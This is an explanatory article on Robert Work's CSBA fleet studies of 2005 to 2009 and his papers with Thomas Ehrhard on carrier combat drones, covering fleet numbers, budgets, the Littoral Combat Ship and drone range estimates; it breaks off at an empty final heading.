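# Robert Work's naval fleet studies at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, 2005–2008

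## What were these studies, and what was the Navy deciding when they appeared?

*Winning the Race* (2005) and *The US Navy: Charting a Course for Tomorrow's Fleet* (early 2009) each present a design for the future US fleet. Robert Work, a retired Marine Corps colonel, wrote both at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank in Washington. In both, he focused less on how many ships the Navy had than on what its ships, aircraft and sensors could do when linked together.

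People who follow military autonomy read the studies mainly because Work later became a leading Pentagon advocate of autonomous systems, as Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014. The fleet studies, along with two papers he co-wrote in the same years on combat drones for aircraft carriers, record his early thinking about machines and networks. But the fleet studies are shipbuilding plans, and Work wrote them during a long argument over how large a fleet the country needed and could afford.

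### Work and CSBA before 2005

CSBA calls itself an independent policy research institute. Its funding came from government contracts and from grants by foundations, companies and individuals. Its director, Andrew Krepinevich, was a prominent writer on how new technology changes armed forces. He had earlier worked in the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that studies long-run military competition.

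Work served as a Marine officer from 1974 until he retired on 1 September 2001. According to the Department of Defense, he commanded an artillery battery and a battalion, directed operations support at the National Reconnaissance Office (the agency that runs US spy satellites), and ended his service as senior aide to the Secretary of the Navy, Richard Danzig. CSBA commissioned a paper from him in spring 2001, and he joined the think tank in 2002, according to the department's official biography, *Robert O. Work*.

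In the commissioned paper, *The Challenge of Maritime Transformation*, Work (2002) answered a complaint then common among naval officers and in Congress that the Navy, at 316 ships, was much weaker than the "600-ship" fleet of the Reagan years. He argued that the smaller fleet had more striking power. In 1989, 48 of the Navy's 123 carriers, battleships and large surface combatants could strike targets ashore at long range; by 2001, 86 of 91 could. He granted that numbers count but held that capability matters more. He also argued that the fleet should no longer be measured against other navies, because its likely opponent was a coastal defense network of sensors and missiles that might not include a single ship. For that fight he proposed a digitally connected fleet of about 300 ships, and he thought the Navy could shrink further and still keep an overpowering advantage for some years.

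His next big subject was the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS), a small, fast warship designed to carry interchangeable equipment. The Navy announced it in November 2001. About twenty months earlier, the smallest future warship in a report to Congress had displaced about 9,000 tons, three times as much as the LCS. A senior Navy leader later admitted that most of the rigorous analysis came after the decision. Work had himself doubted the ship, and in a 2003 report with Krepinevich and Barry Watts he called it the weakest operational link in the Navy's plans.

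A year later he had partly changed his mind. In *Naval Transformation and the Littoral Combat Ship*, Work (2004) argued that small warships still had an important role in clearing mines, screening larger ships and patrolling, and that the LCS might fill it. He saw the LCS more as part of a network than as a ship. It consisted of a hull, a permanent crew, and packages of weapons, sensors and manned or unmanned vehicles, each with its own specialists. The Navy hoped to swap one package for another in under four days. Since no navy had done this on such a scale, Work wanted the Navy to build two small squadrons of rival designs by 2008, then delay full production for at least a year while it tested them.

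### Ships as parts of a network

The subtitle of the 2005 study contains the phrase "naval fleet platform architecture", which means the planned mix of ships, submarines and aircraft in a navy and the formations in which they operate. So two fleets of 300 ships each can have quite different architectures.

A battle network consists of sensors, commanders and weapons on many platforms, linked so that one can find a target and another can strike it. In the 2004 paper, Work explained how the Navy had drifted towards this way of fighting, largely through a change in how its ships launched missiles. Older warships fired missiles from launchers on deck, fed by a rotating magazine below. In the 1980s the Navy began to install the vertical launch system, a block of boxes set into the hull, each of which serves as both magazine and launcher. On the same cruiser hull, the change raised the load from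 88 missiles to 122. The boxes also accepted the Tomahawk, a long-range missile for attacking targets on land, so ships designed to defend aircraft carriers could now strike inland. By 2000, 81 of the Navy's 86 main surface combatants had the system and all 55 attack submarines could fire Tomahawks, so striking power once based on 15 carriers was now also spread across 136 other vessels.

The Navy needed better data links to make full use of its missiles. Since 1961 it had used digital links to share radar tracks among the ships of a group and to assign targets. A newer system, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, was meant to share data accurate enough to aim with, so that a ship could fire at a target its own sensors had not detected.

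Network-centric warfare is the doctrine that grew up around such links. Its proponents hold that forces fight better when they share information than when they act separately. Its best-known promoter was Arthur Cebrowski, a retired admiral and former president of the Naval War College. FORCEnet was the Navy's plan for putting the doctrine into practice. CSBA's *The US Navy* (2009) describes it as a plan to pool data from across the force into a common picture of the battle and let commanders plan and aim together over internet-style connections. Work was already using the term Total Force Battle Network in 2004 for a navy of this kind, measured by the combined capability of its linked forces.

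Work still used older measures of naval strength. At a House hearing in July 2005, he testified that US warships displaced 2.85 million tons in total, compared with 2.66 million for the next 17 navies combined (Work 2005, *Statement of Robert O. Work*). The comparison was good evidence that the Navy was not collapsing, but it was a poor guide to the problem Work had raised in 2002, because fleet tonnage does not account for missile batteries on shore.

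### A fleet without an agreed size

The Navy could not settle on how many ships it wanted. The Pentagon's 2001 defence review had set the figure at 310. Admiral Vern Clark, the Navy's top officer, then championed 375, and later a range of 260 to 325, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *US Navy Capstone Strategies Concepts 2001 2010*. O'Rourke (2005) told Congress in *Potential Navy Force Structure and Shipbuilding Plans* that the Navy had testified it might need only 243 to 302 ships, depending on new technology and on Sea Swap, a scheme to keep ships abroad and fly fresh crews out to them. In February 2006 the Navy, which then had 281 ships, proposed a fleet of 313, partly to end the confusion.

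The mix of ships changed more than the totals show. The figures below, from O'Rourke (2006), *Navy Force Structure and Shipbuilding Plans*, exclude supply, support and some other ships.

| Ship type | 2001 plan | 2002–2004 proposal | Early 2005, low end | Early 2005, high end | 2006 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 12 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Attack submarines | 55 | 55 | 37 | 41 | 48 |
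| Cruisers, destroyers, frigates | 116 | 104 | 67 | 92 | 88 |
| Littoral Combat Ships | 0 | 56 | 63 | 82 | 55 |
| Amphibious ships | 36 | 37 | 17 | 24 | 31 |
| Whole fleet | 310 or 312 | 375 | 260 | 325 | 313 |

Within five years the LCS went from nothing to as much as a quarter of the planned fleet, before one had gone to sea. O'Rourke noted that such volatility made it hard for Congress to oversee the Navy's budget and for shipyards to plan their business.

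The Navy also lacked the money for any of these fleets. Between 2003 and 2008 it spent an average of $11.1 billion a year on new ships, in 2009 dollars. CSBA reported that the Navy's long-range plan for 313 ships would cost $20.4 billion a year by the Navy's own estimate and $22.4 billion by the Congressional Budget Office's. O'Rourke found that the 2006 plan, even if carried out in full, would fall 12 attack submarines short of its own target over the long run, and 26 cruisers and destroyers short when he extended the count to 35 years. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, declined to endorse the 313 figure. In December 2005 he reportedly said that what counted was capabilities, not numbers of ships. Work had been making a similar argument since 2002.

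### The two studies that Congress ordered

In November 2003, while the 375-ship goal was still in force, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to commission two independent studies of possible future fleets. Congress received both in February 2005. The fullest comparison of these studies with Work's is *Navy Force Structure*, published in 2007 by the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress.

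The first came from the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research centre that does much of its work at the Navy's request. Its analysts calculated what the Navy needed to fight wars and to keep ships on station abroad in peacetime, and combined the two. They used only ship types the Navy already had or planned, and arrived at a range of 256 to 380 ships. For the low figure, they assumed that the Navy would rotate crews and base ships overseas more often. Every fleet in the table above fits inside that range, so the study did little to help Congress choose among them.

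The second study, which Cebrowski directed at the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, designed a fleet from scratch. The published version, *Alternative Fleet Architecture Design* (Johnson and Cebrowski 2005), set out four principles. The fleet should present an enemy with as much complexity as possible. It should use smaller ships that devote over 30 percent of their weight to payload, instead of under 10. It should fight as a network, and its equipment should be modular, so that the Navy could change a ship's weapons and sensors without rebuilding it.

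Eight new designs followed from this. Four were 57,000-ton ships that shared a cheap, merchant-style hull: a carrier, a missile ship, an amphibious assault ship and a "mother ship" for small craft. The others were a 13,500-ton carrier capable of 50 to 60 knots, a non-nuclear submarine, and fast combatants of 1,000 tons and 100 tons. Cebrowski's team combined the designs into three sample fleets of 558, 774 and 846 ships, and calculated that each would cost the same as the equivalent part of the 375-ship Navy. Small combatants made up more than 70 percent of the ships in each fleet. The larger carrier would have 15 unmanned aircraft and 36 manned ones, the smaller carrier would have 8 unmanned and 10 manned, and several of the big ships had space for unmanned boats and submersibles.

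It is hard to say how much better such a fleet would fight. The Congressional Research Service thought it too unlike the Navy's planned fleet for an easy comparison, and pointed out that the small ships depended on new technology to carry their promised payloads. Cebrowski's own team found that the small, fast ships did well as long as their numbers and speed made it harder for an enemy to hide. When the enemy could still hide and deceive, the Navy's planned fleet was often as good, and sometimes better.

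CSBA produced the third study, Work's, on its own initiative rather than at Congress's request, and made it available in March 2005, a month after the other two. The Congressional Research Service judged that it challenged Navy thinking more than the first study but less than Cebrowski's. Work reasoned from the history of the US and other navies, and he designed his fleet to fit a ship budget of about $10 billion a year. He also explained more fully than the other two studies how to get from the existing fleet to the new one.

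### Titles and dates

Work's *Winning the Race: A Naval Fleet Platform Architecture for Enduring Maritime Supremacy* circulated in March 2005 as a slide deck. The Congressional Research Service cites it by slide number, up to slide 319. The 2005 study on CSBA's website has a different title, *To Take and Keep the Lead*, and is dated 1 December 2005. CSBA elsewhere calls it a monograph. The new title adapts a motto of Thomas Hardy, the British admiral and friend of Nelson.

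The slide deck and the monograph are very probably versions of one study. They have the same subtitle, and both treat naval competition as a race, an image Work also used at the House hearing in July, halfway between their dates. This suggests that he spent 2005 turning his slides into prose, although CSBA's page for the monograph doesn't mention the deck. The distinction matters for the fleet numbers because the Congressional Research Service's summary is based on Senate testimony from April 2005, and so describes the fleet in the slides. Work may have changed details by December.

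Writers often date *Charting a Course* to 2008, but CSBA's website gives 18 February 2009. Two days after that date, the news site Military.com reported in *CSBA's 20 Billion a Year Shipbuilding Plan* that the think tank had "finally released" the study and that Work had given a briefing on it that week.

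## What fleets did the two studies propose, and how did the proposals fare?

Work began *Winning the Race* with history, treating naval power as a race with no finish, and asked whether the US fleet suited the country's strategy for that race. According to CSBA, the United States was content to take part until about 1890, then set out to lead, and was leading by 1945. Work argued that the fleet's structure had changed as technology and the country's enemies changed, and that it needed to change again after the Cold War.

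Work gave the Navy three tasks: to help fight terrorism, to prepare for regional opponents with nuclear weapons, and to hedge against a naval competition with China. He derived four forces from these tasks. One would project power from the sea and deter regional opponents, one would patrol the world and help defend the United States, one would break through the sensors and missiles an enemy might use to keep ships away, and one would provide nuclear deterrence. The four forces totaled 373 or 375 ships, according to the Congressional Research Service. The figures differ because Work left open whether to buy two extra destroyers to keep shipyards in business.

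### A fleet for $10 billion a year

The total nearly matched the 375-ship goal the Navy had just dropped, but Work wanted to build his fleet for about $10 billion a year. If ships last 35 years, a fleet of 373 needs about 11 new ones a year, which leaves a little over $900 million for each. The Navy was preparing to build the DDG-1000, a large stealthy destroyer then known as the DD(X), and expected the first one to cost $3.3 billion.

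Work's fleet had 10 large aircraft carriers, two fewer than in the Navy's 375-ship proposal, and 4 medium carriers of about 40,000 tons, adapted from an amphibious assault ship. It also had 54 attack submarines, 84 Littoral Combat Ships (LCS) and 32 amphibious ships. Eight new formations, called "distributed expeditionary strike bases," would each combine four amphibious ships with a cruiser, three destroyers, two LCSs and a submarine carrying cruise missiles. Lockheed and General Dynamics had rival LCS designs, and Work proposed buying 42 of each and operating them in pairs so that each could offset the other's weaknesses.

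Some of the savings came from reusing one hull design. The Navy had already paid to design the LPD-17, an amphibious transport ship, and planned to build nine. Work wanted 24, and proposed using the same hull for new command ships, hospital ships and tenders.

Work also proposed to save money by waiting. Since no other navy was close to catching up, he thought the United States could wait for rivals to reveal their plans before it committed to expensive new ships. He later credited this idea, the "strategy of the second move", to his CSBA colleague Krepinevich. Work would therefore have built a single DDG-1000, paid for from the research budget, and two other experimental ships to compete with it. The results would feed into a new warship, the SCX, at a third to a half of the DDG-1000's price, with production starting in 2015. Based on the Navy's estimate of $2.1 billion for the fifth DDG-1000,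 an SCX would cost roughly $700 million to $1 billion.

Work had a similar plan for submarines. The Navy would keep buying one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, ending with perhaps 20, while it designed an "undersea superiority system" that would cost half to two-thirds as much. By 2019 it would be buying two or three of those a year.

The budget left little room for these designs to fail. Work's *The 313-Ship Fleet and the Navy's 30-Year Shipbuilding Plan* (2006) gave a target price of about $400 million for an LCS and the Navy's figure of $7.9 billion for a new carrier. At those prices, six LCSs a year and a carrier every five years would alone take about 40 percent of the $10 billion annual budget.

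### Could cheaper ships match the expensive ones?

Work claimed that his fleet would be as capable as the Navy's planned one and cost less. The Congressional Research Service thought a cheaper submarine might well equal the Virginia class, because several new submarine technologies had appeared since the Navy designed that class in the 1990s. It doubted that the SCX could match the DDG-1000 at half the price, because the Navy had designed the DDG-1000 only in the previous few years and little had changed since then to make that possible. If the SCX was less capable than the DDG-1000, Work's fleet would be less capable than the Navy's planned one.

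Work's July 2005 testimony on the destroyer shows how he might have answered this, though it was not a reply to it. He argued that the DDG-1000's best features did not depend on its hull. The Navy was already planning to put the same radars on its new carriers, and it could fit the long-range gun to an LPD-17. He also questioned how much the extra capability was worth. He cited an assessment that the DDG-1000 would be only 15 percent more effective than existing destroyers against swarms of small boats, a job the Navy was in any case giving to the LCS. When asked whether the ship's much lower visibility to enemy sensors justified its price, 10 of 14 admirals said no.

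His main argument was about networks. A sea-skimming missile stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is close, so a better radar on the same ship is of limited help. A radar aircraft overhead can detect the missile much earlier and pass its track to the ship through the Cooperative Engagement Capability. Work said that adding the Navy's E-2C radar aircraft would increase the network's search volume by 250 percent. On this view, the Navy should judge a new destroyer by what it would add to a fleet that already has such aircraft.

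This is a good argument against buying many DDG-1000s, but it doesn't fully answer the Congressional Research Service. Work had promised ships of equal capability, but the network argument is that they need not be equal. That argument also relies on the links working in battle, and moving an expensive radar to a cheaper hull saves money only on the hull.

The DDG-1000's history was a further reason for caution. It descended from a 1990s design that the Navy meant to be the cheap part of its surface fleet, at $750 million a ship. Work blamed the later rise in cost on the Navy's habit of adding requirements, which could also have made the SCX more expensive.

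### Measuring a network

By 2009 Work had put the network at the centre of his account of naval strength. His Total Force Battle Network (TFBN) includes aircraft, sensors and command systems as well as ships. It is part of a 583-ship "National Fleet", which also includes the Coast Guard, the Marine Corps and the civilian-crewed Military Sealift Command, and part of a larger network of all the armed services.

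The Navy's leaders already accepted the basic idea. According to O'Rourke, Admiral Clark told the Senate in February 2005 that the number of ships was "no longer adequate to gauge the health or combat capability of the Navy". Work went further by designing a fleet around that idea. But he had no unit for measuring a network, and when he compared the US Navy with others, he went back to counting ships, tons and missiles.

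Work's best-known comparison is the "thirteen-navy standard". Nineteenth-century Britain aimed for a two-navy standard, a fleet as large as the next two combined. Work applied the same test to the US Navy and found in 2009 that it equalled the next thirteen. CSBA expressed this as a standard of "aggregate fleet combat power" and counted support from the rest of the National Fleet and the other services. Work based the number on tonnage, which he considered the best stand-in for a fleet's overall capability.

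The answer depends heavily on what one counts. In his 2005 testimony Work used three measures for the same fleets:

| Measure, end of 2004 | United States | Next 17 navies combined | Work's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship tonnage | 2.85 million | 2.66 million | 17-navy standard |
| Surface warships over 2,000 tons | 101 | 366 | Slightly over a two-navy standard |
| Capacity for larger missiles on surface warships | 7,566 | 5,262 | 17-navy standard |

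The other navies' ships could also carry 2,978 smaller air-defence missiles, which would put their missile total above the American figure. Work still gave the United States the lead because one American launch cell can hold four small missiles in place of a large one. His figures counted space for missiles, and he acknowledged that the US Navy lagged in buying missiles to fill it.

Tonnage gives some indication of how far ships can travel and how much they can carry. In *Sinking the Next-13-Navies Fallacy*, Holmes (2014), a professor at the Naval War College, accepted that this was an advantage but denied that it amounted to fighting strength. He was answering a journalist who had repeated the thirteen-navy figure, and he pointed out that most of the thirteen navies belonged to allies or friends. In a war near China, the US fleet would face land-based aircraft and missiles as well as the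 Chinese navy. Only part of the US fleet would be available, since keeping one carrier on station abroad takes at least three based at home.

Work would have agreed with much of this. The 2009 study no longer treats comparison with foreign navies as an adequate test. Its test is whether the fleet could fight two overlapping regional wars while keeping ships abroad in peacetime. The thirteen-navy figure supports the narrower conclusion that no rival was about to take control of the open ocean. Work used the figure mainly to argue that the Navy had time to choose its next ships carefully.

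### The 2009 fleet

In *Charting a Course*, Work accepted that a fleet of about 300 ships was roughly the right size, but argued that the Navy planned to buy the wrong mix and could not pay for it. He worried most about the maritime reconnaissance-strike complex, an opponent's linked sensors and long-range missiles, built to find and hit ships far from its coast. He thought it would force carriers and surface warships to fight from further away than the Navy planned. He also expected enemies to build their own networks under water.

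CSBA recommended stopping the DDG-1000 after three ships and restarting production of the older Arleigh Burke class (DDG-51) in 2010. The Navy would put off its planned cruiser, the CG(X), until at least 2015 and begin designing a modular "large battle network combatant" to replace its cruisers and destroyers. It would buy two Virginia-class submarines a year by 2011 and start building a carrier every five years instead of every four. Work also wanted to bring combat drones to carriers sooner.

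Work kept the Navy's target of 55 Littoral Combat Ships (LCSs) but proposed building at most four a year and continuing production after the Navy reached 55. The Navy planned to build about six a year until 2016 and then none until 2030. Work had warned in 2006 that shipyards could not keep their workers through gaps like that.

Work proposed seven Global Fleet Stations, spread from the Caribbean to the western Pacific, for everyday cooperation with smaller navies. Each would have a retired amphibious ship as its headquarters, along with a frigate derived from a Coast Guard cutter, a fast transport, four patrol ships and 13 river boats. The stations would give the Navy a regular presence in places where the job didn't require a destroyer.

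The table compares the two fleets. The 2009 ship totals are those Work gave when he presented the study.

| | *Winning the Race* (2005) | *Charting a Course* (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly shipbuilding budget | About $10 billion | $21.8 billion |
| Large aircraft carriers | 10 | 10 |
| Attack submarines | 54 | 48 |
| Virginia-class purchases | 1 a year | 2 a year |
| DDG-1000s | 1 | 3 |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 84 or 86 | 88, later 80 |
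| Littoral Combat Ships | 84 | 55 |
| Amphibious ships | 32 | 33 |

The budget changed far more than the fleet did. In 2006 Work still thought $10 billion to $13 billion a year was a prudent target. Three years later his own plan cost $21.8 billion a year, including $19.9 billion for new ships. That total was nearly three-quarters more than the $12.6 billion a year the Navy had spent on shipbuilding from 2003 to 2008, and CSBA conceded that even $20 billion might be too optimistic. The plan was still cheaper than the Navy's. The Congressional Budget Office put new ships under the Navy's plan at $22.4 billion a year, excluding replacements for the ballistic missile submarines, which Work's figure included.

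Part of the increase came from giving up on very cheap new designs. Work had dropped the half-price submarine and now advised the Navy to get as much as it could from ships already in production. He still wanted a new surface warship, but the price limit had risen to $2.5 billion, at least double what he had hoped to pay for an SCX, so the Congressional Research Service's doubt looks well founded for surface warships.

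### What the Navy did

The Navy followed several of the 2009 recommendations, but it had made some of those decisions before CSBA published its advice. In March 2008 Roughead (2008), then the Navy's top officer, was still asking Congress for another DDG-1000, but by July the Navy wanted to end the programme early and return to the DDG-51. The Navy had also planned for years to buy two Virginia-class submarines annually but kept postponing the date. In December 2008 it signed a contract to reach that rate in 2011. Work's advice on submarines supported the Navy's position and reversed his own advice of 2005.

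Work has a better claim to have influenced the DDG-1000 decision, because he had been arguing for a very short production run since 2005. The timing also suggests some influence. In April 2009, seven weeks after the study came out, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates announced a limit of three DDG-1000s, a restart of the DDG-51, a delay to the CG(X) and a five-year interval between carriers, all of which match Work's recommendations. But Gates also postponed the eleventh LPD-17, which Work wanted immediately, and the Pentagon had its own budget reasons for each of these cuts. In May Work became Under Secretary of the Navy, its second-ranking civilian, which makes any later influence of the study hard to separate from his own.

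The Navy built the three DDG-1000s and cancelled the CG(X). It has kept buying DDG-51s instead of building Work's modular replacement, and its 2027 budget includes more destroyers and a new battleship, according to the U.S. Navy. In 2005, Work advised avoiding very large surface warships while the United States was so far ahead. China's navy has grown a great deal since then, so the battleship is not simply a rejection of his advice.

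The LCS has the worst record of any ship in the two studies. Neither Work nor the Navy originated it. By Work's account in 2006, the Secretary of Defense's office forced it on a reluctant Navy as the condition for keeping its large destroyer. The Navy set the 55-ship target itself. Work can be faulted for wanting 84 in 2005, a year after advising that two small squadrons be tested before full production.

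The Navy stopped well short of either number. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Navy asked in its 2020 budget to switch to a new frigate. It commissioned the last of 35 LCSs in May 2026. *The last 'little crappy ship'*, by the CNN reporter Lendon, put the programme's cost at $60 billion. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found that the ships' ability to do their job was unproven, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says LCS Needs Comprehensive Plan To Address Deficiencies, Implement Lessons*.

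Some littoral combat ships are already leaving service. The U.S. Navy's *Navy to Decommission Littoral Combat Ship Fort Worth* (2026) scheduled the third ship, Fort Worth, to retire in July 2026. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Decommissions its Sixth Freedom-Class Littoral Combat Ship* noted that it was the sixth ship of the Lockheed design to retire and had at least 11 years of planned service left. The Navy said it would spend the savings on improving the rest.

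The Navy has found a use for the ship in clearing mines, one of the roles Work singled out in 2004. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that LCSs with mine-clearing equipment could replace the old minesweepers and helicopters in the Middle East. There is still little evidence that the ships clear mines well. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, a review by the Pentagon's operational testing office, records no operational tests of that equipment in the 2025 fiscal year.

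Work's plan for the LPD-17 fared somewhat better. The Navy had 13 in commission by July 2025, according to Maritime Magazines' *The Fleet Has to Get Bigger and That's a Big Challenge*. That is far fewer than the 24 he proposed in 2005 but more than the nine the Navy had planned. The Navy also chose the LPD-17 design to replace its older landing ships, as Work had recommended in 2009.

Work underestimated the Navy's shipbuilding budgets and overestimated what they would buy. According to the opening statement at a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), recent requests for battle force ships were roughly $30 billion a year. Adjusted for general inflation, that is close to the $20 billion he had feared the Navy would not get. The fleet had 291 ships, 11 more than when he published *Charting a Course*.

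## What place did the studies give to unmanned systems?

Neither fleet study gave unmanned systems a large role. The Congressional Research Service's account of the 2005 design lists no major unmanned programme. The most likely place for unmanned vehicles in that fleet was the equipment packages of its Littoral Combat Ships. Cebrowski's team had gone much further, making drones a large share of the aircraft on both its carriers.

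The 2009 study recommended more, but mainly research. It called for a development programme for autonomous undersea vehicles, other unmanned underwater systems and small crewed submersibles. It also said the Navy should "consider accelerating" the trials and entry into service of a combat drone for carriers. This is weaker than the advice on ships, which includes numbers and dates. However, a shipbuilding plan is an awkward place to argue for an aircraft, and Work had already made that argument elsewhere.

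Work made the case for carrier-based combat drones in two papers with Thomas Ehrhard, who had written a doctoral thesis on the history of drones in the US armed forces. *The Unmanned Combat Air System Carrier Demonstration Program* (Ehrhard and Work, 2007) set out the argument in 39 pages, and *Range, Persistence, Stealth, and Networking* (Ehrhard and Work, 2008) expanded it to book length. In both, they urged Congress and the Pentagon to protect UCAS-D, the Navy's programme to prove that a combat drone could operate from a carrier.

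### Why carriers needed a longer reach

Carrier aircraft in 2008 were best at striking targets 200 to 450 nautical miles from the ship. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and all distances below are in nautical miles.) In the early 1980s every attack aircraft on a carrier could reach 600 miles or more. The Navy then replaced many of them with the F/A-18, which was more reliable but usually struck targets 200 to 250 miles away.

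Guided bombs hid the carrier's loss of reach by letting its aircraft hit more targets. Ehrhard and Work cited Navy figures showing that one carrier's aircraft could hit 162 targets a day in 1989 and would be able to hit 1,080 by 2010. Both figures assume targets only 200 miles away, so this nearly sevenfold rise in the Navy's usual measure of a carrier's power did not reflect its shrinking reach.

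The Navy could accept short-range aircraft because its carriers had rarely faced a serious threat. According to Ehrhard and Work, no sailor aboard a US carrier had died from enemy action since the Second World War. They expected China to pose such a threat with long-range sensors, submarines, strike aircraft, and ballistic missiles whose warheads could steer towards a ship. If these weapons kept carriers 600 to 700 miles from the Chinese coast, only 20 of the aircraft planned for a carrier in 2020 would have the range and stealth to operate over the Taiwan Strait.

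Tankers could extend an aircraft's range, but its pilot still tired, and Ehrhard and Work put the practical limit for a fighter crew at about ten hours. Navy pilots reached that limit in 2001, when they flew up to 900 miles to targets in Afghanistan with help from Air Force tankers. Each carrier managed only 30 to 40 flights a day during those operations, and keeping aircraft overhead around the clock normally took two carriers, one working by day and one by night.

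### What the drone was supposed to do

Ehrhard and Work reserved the term "unmanned combat air system" for a stealthy aircraft that could survive inside modern air defences. This excluded the Reaper, the armed drone then flying over Afghanistan and Iraq, which a capable enemy could easily shoot down.

Their model was Northrop Grumman's X-47B, a tailless flying wing 38 feet long. With its wings folded, it would take up less deck space than an F/A-18, but its planned combat radius (how far away it could carry out a mission and still return without refuelling) was about 1,500 miles. Its shape produces less drag, and it has more room for fuel than a piloted aircraft of similar size. Removing the tail and cockpit also makes an aircraft harder for radar to detect from any direction. A tailless aircraft has to approach a carrier with its nose high, which would block a pilot's view of the deck but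 isn't a problem for a computer.

With aerial refuelling, the drone could fly for 50 to 100 hours. The lower figure reflects how long a jet engine can run before it needs fresh lubricant. Ehrhard and Work calculated how many patrols a squadron of 12 could keep up day and night, assuming 90 percent of the aircraft were fit to fly and each needed two hours on deck between missions.

The paper does not show the whole calculation, but its results can be reproduced from other figures it gives. At any time 10.8 of the 12 drones are available. Each flies for 50 hours and spends two on deck, so a full cycle takes 52 hours. When the patrol area is 3,250 miles away, the round trip at 450 knots takes 14.4 hours, which leaves 35.6 hours in the area. On average, 10.8 × 35.6 ÷ 52, or 7.4 drones, are in the area. If each spends two of every seven hours flying to and from a tanker, about five remain on patrol.

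| Distance from carrier | Hours flying out and back | Drones in the area | Drones on patrol | Ehrhard and Work's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,250 miles | 14.4 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 1,750 miles | 7.8 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 500 miles | 2.2 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 7 |

The patrol figures are sound if the assumptions behind them are sound. But at the longest distance, the drones would need about 25 refuellings a day, not counting those on the way there and back. The Navy had no large tankers of its own, so most of this fuel would have to come from land-based Air Force aircraft.

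### From Pearl Harbor to the Taiwan Strait

Both papers use the example of a crisis that begins near Taiwan while a carrier is at Pearl Harbor. The carrier sets sail and immediately launches a flight of drones, which refuel twice and reach the Taiwan Strait in "just over ten hours". Ehrhard and Work said in 2008 that the drones could then patrol for over six hours before needing more fuel.

The flight time is about right, since 4,440 miles at 450 knots takes 9.9 hours and refuelling would add a little. A carrier moving at 30 knots would need more than five days to bring the F-35C, the Navy's planned stealth fighter, within its 650-mile radius. An F-35C could fly the whole way from Hawaii with four more refuellings than the drone, but its pilot would be exhausted and would have to land in Taiwan or Okinawa.

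The estimate of six hours on patrol over the Strait leaves less margin. The drone can fly about 3,000 miles on a full tank, so it must refuel once on the way and again near the end. Ehrhard and Work thought the last refuelling would give it seven or eight more hours in the air. Spending six of those over the Strait would leave one or two for flying between the tanker and the patrol area, so the tanker could be no more than 225 to 450 miles away. They put the range of the longest-range Russian anti-aircraft missile at 250 miles, and Chinese fighters could go further. In 2007 they had claimed only "over five hours" on patrol for almost the same distance, which would let the tanker stay further from these threats.

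Another figure in the example looks wrong. Ehrhard and Work gave each drone a patrol area with a 200-mile radius and said it could attack any target there within 15 minutes. At 450 knots, a drone would cover only about 112 miles in that time. The claim makes more sense if the area is 200 miles across.

Even if everything worked, the first force to arrive would be only five drones, carrying a total of either 10 one-ton bombs or 60 small ones. They might sink some landing ships and would help commanders see what was happening, but they would not stop an invasion alone.

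The largest assumption concerns the tankers, which would fly from Guam or Japan. Ehrhard and Work noted that Chinese analysts openly discussed attacking US bases, including those on Guam. A longer-range drone needs fewer refuellings than a fighter, but on this mission it still depends on tankers from land bases, which carriers are supposed to make less necessary.

The example also assumes that the communications network can support every flight. Owen Cote, a naval specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried that an enemy could attack the data links between drones and their operators. Ehrhard and Work replied that the F-35 and other new piloted aircraft would need strong links too. This is only a partial answer, because a pilot who loses contact can still judge what to do next, while a drone must return home, follow its earlier orders or make its own decisions.

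### Fighting from a distance

The flight from Hawaii was the first step in a larger plan, which Ehrhard and Work called the "Outer Network Battle". Carriers would stay about 1,600 miles from China, out of range of most of its weapons, while drones searched for radars and mobile missile launchers inside the country. Some drones would carry missiles to shoot down ballistic missiles as they rose. As the Chinese network weakened, the carriers would move closer and send in their piloted aircraft. Ehrhard and Work suggested that the Navy and Air Force write a joint "AirSea Battle Doctrine" for such a war.

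In this plan, the drone fits Work's larger idea of the fleet as a battle network. It can find a target for another weapon, relay data from sensors on the ground or in the sea, or carry missiles for a piloted aircraft to direct. Ehrhard and Work did not expect drones to replace pilots soon, and thought air-to-air combat would require pilots "for quite some time".

The plan also requires attacks deep inside a country with nuclear weapons. Ehrhard and Work conceded in a footnote that any attack on the Chinese mainland would be "fraught with risks". Elsewhere they suggested that a hostile nuclear state might hesitate to threaten anyone if its leaders could not tell whether stealthy drones were already overhead. But those leaders could also respond to that uncertainty by using their missiles early, for fear of losing them.

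### What "autonomous" meant

In these papers, "autonomous" mostly refers to how a drone flies. A person can steer it from a distance, a computer can fly it, or the two can share the work. Examples include a small helicopter drone that landed itself on a ship in 2006 and a surveillance drone that routinely landed itself on runways. Ehrhard and Work also wanted drones that could refuel without a human pilot at the controls.

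Ehrhard and Work were also interested in cooperation between drones. In August 2004, one ground controller handled two Boeing X-45A test aircraft at once. In February 2005, the same two aircraft responded to an unexpected target by working out which of them had the right weapon, position and fuel to attack it. Ehrhard and Work saw this as an early sign that drones could fight together "on their own". They don't mention whether a person approved the attack. They also imagined five drones with enough artificial intelligence to follow a group of terrorists that split up.

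In one passage of their 2007 paper, Ehrhard and Work recommended research on automated target recognition because a drone able to process its own images would need to send less data home. The paper does not discuss who should decide to fire.

In the 2008 paper, Ehrhard and Work wrote that operations against weapons of mass destruction would need "assured, rapid man-in-the-loop decision protocols", meaning that a person would take part in each decision. For hunting terrorists, they wanted to shorten the time between finding a target, receiving permission to attack and releasing a weapon. In both passages a human gives permission, and the stated concern is speed. Neither explains how much the person would need to know, or what a drone should do if it lost contact after finding a target.

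### Why the Navy hesitated

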